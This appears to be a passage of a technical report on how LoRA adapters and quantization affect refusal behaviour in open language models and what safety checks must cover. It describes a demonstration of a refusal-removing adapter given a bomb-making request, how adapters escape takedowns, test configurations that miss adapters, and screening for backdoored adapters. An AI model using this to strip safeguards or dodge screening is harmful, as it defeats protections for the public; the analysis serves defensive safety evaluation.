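"Same base model" in this advice must mean the same released model, not the same file. Otherwise, an adapter trained at full precision could run only at full precision, and the two recommendations would conflict. Ollama's tool can quantize 16-bit models to Q4_K_M, and users can attach an adapter to a GGUF file, according to the guide.

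People who train QLoRA adapters must also choose which weights to merge them into. *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, quotes the documentation for a trainer that uses DPO, a method that teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The quoted documentation recommends expanding the quantized base to 16 bits before merging. The adapter is then merged into the same weights it was trained with, apart from 16-bit rounding, so its correction for quantization error still fits. The original 16-bit weights don't contain the error that this correction offsets.

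Expanding the base first is more faithful if the merged model stays at 16 bits. The resulting file is several times larger than the 4-bit base, and quantizing it again would round an already rounded model. Starting from W may therefore be better for someone who wants a 4-bit merged file, even though C no longer fits. No experiment covered so far compares the two routes for adapters that change refusal.

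PiSSA adapters, which Hugging Face supports, depend on their base even more strongly. A PiSSA adapter starts from the strongest directions of the weight matrix W instead of from zero, and training freezes W − B₀A₀ as the base, where B₀A₀ is the adapter's starting value. The raw adapter therefore contains a large part of W along with the new behaviour. Loading it on the ordinary base would count that part twice and damage the replies even without any rounding, so its maker has to convert it to an ordinary adapter before sharing it.

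### Sharing a refusal-removing adapter

Applying a ready-made refusal-removing adapter to a separately quantized model is an established practice. *Introducing GGUF-my-LoRA*, a community article published on Hugging Face's site on 1 November 2024, announced a service that converts PEFT adapters to GGUF so that llama.cpp can load them beside a GGUF model. Its example ran a refusal-removing adapter on a Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

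The demonstration sent one request for bomb-making instructions to the model in three configurations. Without the adapter, the model declined and suggested a crisis helpline. With the adapter at normal strength, it treated the request as being about a harmless do-it-yourself or creative project and gave no dangerous instructions. With the adapter reversed and its strength increased fivefold, the model declined again.

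The adapter clearly changed the reply, but the example does not show the model successfully complying with a harmful request. A program that searched for refusal phrases would count the middle reply as a success for the adapter, while a judge looking for harmful content would not. Reversing the adapter adds little information because the model had already refused without it.

Rounding may not explain the weak result. Judging by its name, the adapter was made for Llama 3, but the demonstration used Llama 3.1. The two 8-billion-parameter models have matrices of the same shapes, so the adapter fits, but their weights differ. The mismatch, the rounding, random sampling or the adapter itself could have produced the evasive reply. Running the adapter on the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 would have helped separate these explanations, and running it on Llama 3 would have tested the mismatch.

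Users often end up with a 4-bit base without choosing one. If a user gives llama.cpp a Hugging Face repository name without a precision, it downloads the Q4_K_M file, or the first file in the repository if there is no Q4_K_M version. An adapter shared for llama.cpp is therefore likely to run with Q4_K_M weights, even if its maker tested it only at 16 bits. Q4_K_M changed refusal less than most other quantization types in the audits by Kaya and Kadadekar, so the default is probably a fairly favourable case for separate loading.

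Upload counts are a poor measure of how people use modified models. Someone sharing an adapter publishes one file, which users combine with base models that may come from other repositories, while someone sharing merged models may publish a dozen files for one modification. Merged files will therefore look more common even if equal numbers of people use each kind. Download counts have a similar problem, because someone who already has the base model downloads only the adapter, while each new precision of a merged model requires another large download.

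### One adapter for many copies

Adapters are easy to distribute because they are much smaller than merged models. A rank-16 adapter that changes every attention and feed-forward matrix of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contains about 42 million numbers, which take up 84 MB at 16 bits each. Merged copies in all 13 GGUF types that Kurt tested would take up at least 45 GiB, more than 500 times as much as the adapter.

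An adapter's uploader does not need to know which quantized copies of the base model exist. If someone later quantizes the same model in a new way, the old adapter will still fit, as long as the program supports the new format. The matrices also have the same shapes in closely related models, so the file may load on a later release or on somebody else's fine-tuned version. However, an adapter that loads without an error may still not work as its maker intended, as the Llama 3.1 demonstration shows.

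Merged files are less flexible than separate adapters but easier to use. They run in programs that don't support adapters, and users don't have to match an adapter to its base model. A user can also move the file to another computer and keep the modification without knowing that an adapter was involved.

These differences affect what a hub can achieve by removing files. If it takes down one merged build, the other precisions stay online, and a moderator would have to find each of them. Taking down an adapter removes a single small file that could have served every build, but copies are easy to make. The conversion service in the 2024 announcement creates a new repository on the user's account, so deleting the original adapter would not delete the converted copy. A hub also cannot remove an adapter that someone has merged and stored locally.

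Requiring uploaders to label their files would also help. A useful label would state the exact base model, the training precision, and whether the uploader merged the adapter before or after quantization. Without those details, two files with the same model name and "Q4_K_M" in the title can come from different calculations, which llama.cpp's companion tool makes possible.

### What a safety check has to cover

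Rounding alone can change how often a model refuses, and the size of the change depends on the build. Refusal results from the 16-bit model therefore may not hold for a 4-bit version, and results from one 4-bit build may not hold for another. An adapter adds its own change, and one can also be built to behave differently once the base is quantized, so checks should run in the configuration people will use.

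That configuration includes settings unrelated to rounding, such as temperature. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp and Ollama's reference both give a default temperature of 0.8, while many refusal tests run at temperature 0 to make the results repeatable. Larsen found that verdicts on the same prompts changed much more often at temperature 1 than at 0. A 2% refusal rate measured at temperature 0 may therefore not exactly match the rate in a home user's program, even with identical weights.

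Ollama users can also package a system message, a prompt template and example conversations with a model. Any of these can change how often the model refuses. A comparison between a 16-bit model in PEFT and a 4-bit copy in Ollama may therefore reflect differences in the template or system message as much as the effect of quantization.

Separate loading also makes the model's behaviour depend on the request. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that clients select an adapter by name, as they would another model, and that the server can process requests for the base and several adapters together. An operator who tests the base model would learn little about the adapters on the same server, and one who tests a harmless adapter might leave the unmodified base available to users.

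Operators can restrict adapters to certain layers, which the vLLM project suggests for improving speed. An adapter that changes attention and feed-forward matrices would then act on only some of them, even though its file is the same one its maker tested. The effect of an adapter that changes refusal behavior may depend on passing a threshold, so applying half of its changes might not produce half of its effect.

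Some models also apply adapters automatically when the input contains images or sound. vLLM lets operators register a default adapter for each type of input, but allows only one adapter per prompt. If a prompt contains two types with different adapters, the server applies neither. With default adapters registered for images and sound, a prompt with an image but no sound would run with an adapter, while a prompt with only text, or with both an image and sound, would run on the unmodified base. A refusal test that uses only text would therefore not test the adapters.

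If the operator turns on loading at run time, the adapters on a server can change after the test. vLLM disables run-time loading by default and warns against using it in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. Its optional plugin for downloading adapters from Hugging Face's hub carries a similar warning. An operator can also replace an adapter's weights under the same name, which is useful in reinforcement learning because the adapter changes after every round of training. The name then no longer identifies what was tested. Recording a cryptographic hash of the adapter, a short code that changes whenever the file does, would solve this.

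A server may also run the wrong calculation without reporting an error. Adapter files for mixture-of-experts models come in two layouts, one with separate matrices for each sub-network and one with those matrices stacked together. When an operator allows both on one server, vLLM relies on the operator to declare each file's layout. A wrong declaration puts the weights in the wrong places and produces garbled output, so a test should include ordinary questions as well as harmful ones.

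Screening adapter files before anyone runs them could avoid much of this testing. A hub can read B and A, and researchers have trained detectors that use only these matrices to try to recognize adapters with hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave on particular inputs. Reading weights takes much less compute than generating thousands of replies. It also doesn't require choosing a base precision, although this is a weakness when the behaviour depends on the base.

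A detector for hidden triggers may miss an ordinary refusal-removing adapter, whose maker usually has no reason to hide its purpose. It may also miss harmless-looking fine-tuning that lowers refusals by accident, as training on school mathematics did in *RefusalGuard*. Checking the adapter's output for known refusal directions might catch some of these cases, but adapters that reduce over-refusal probably change the same directions and would cause false alarms.

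Merging makes screening harder. At 16 bits, a hub that has the original model can subtract its weights from the merged file and recover most adapters' changes closely. At 4 bits, the difference is no longer a clean low-rank matrix. In the worked example, merging before quantization moves only about 2% of the weights, each by a whole step. A screener could look for those weights by comparing the file with a 4-bit copy of the original model, but both would have to come from the same quantizer with the same settings. Programs differ in how they round the same weights, as the NVFP4 conversions by Li, Wang and colleagues showed, so a mismatch does not prove that the file contains a hidden adapter.
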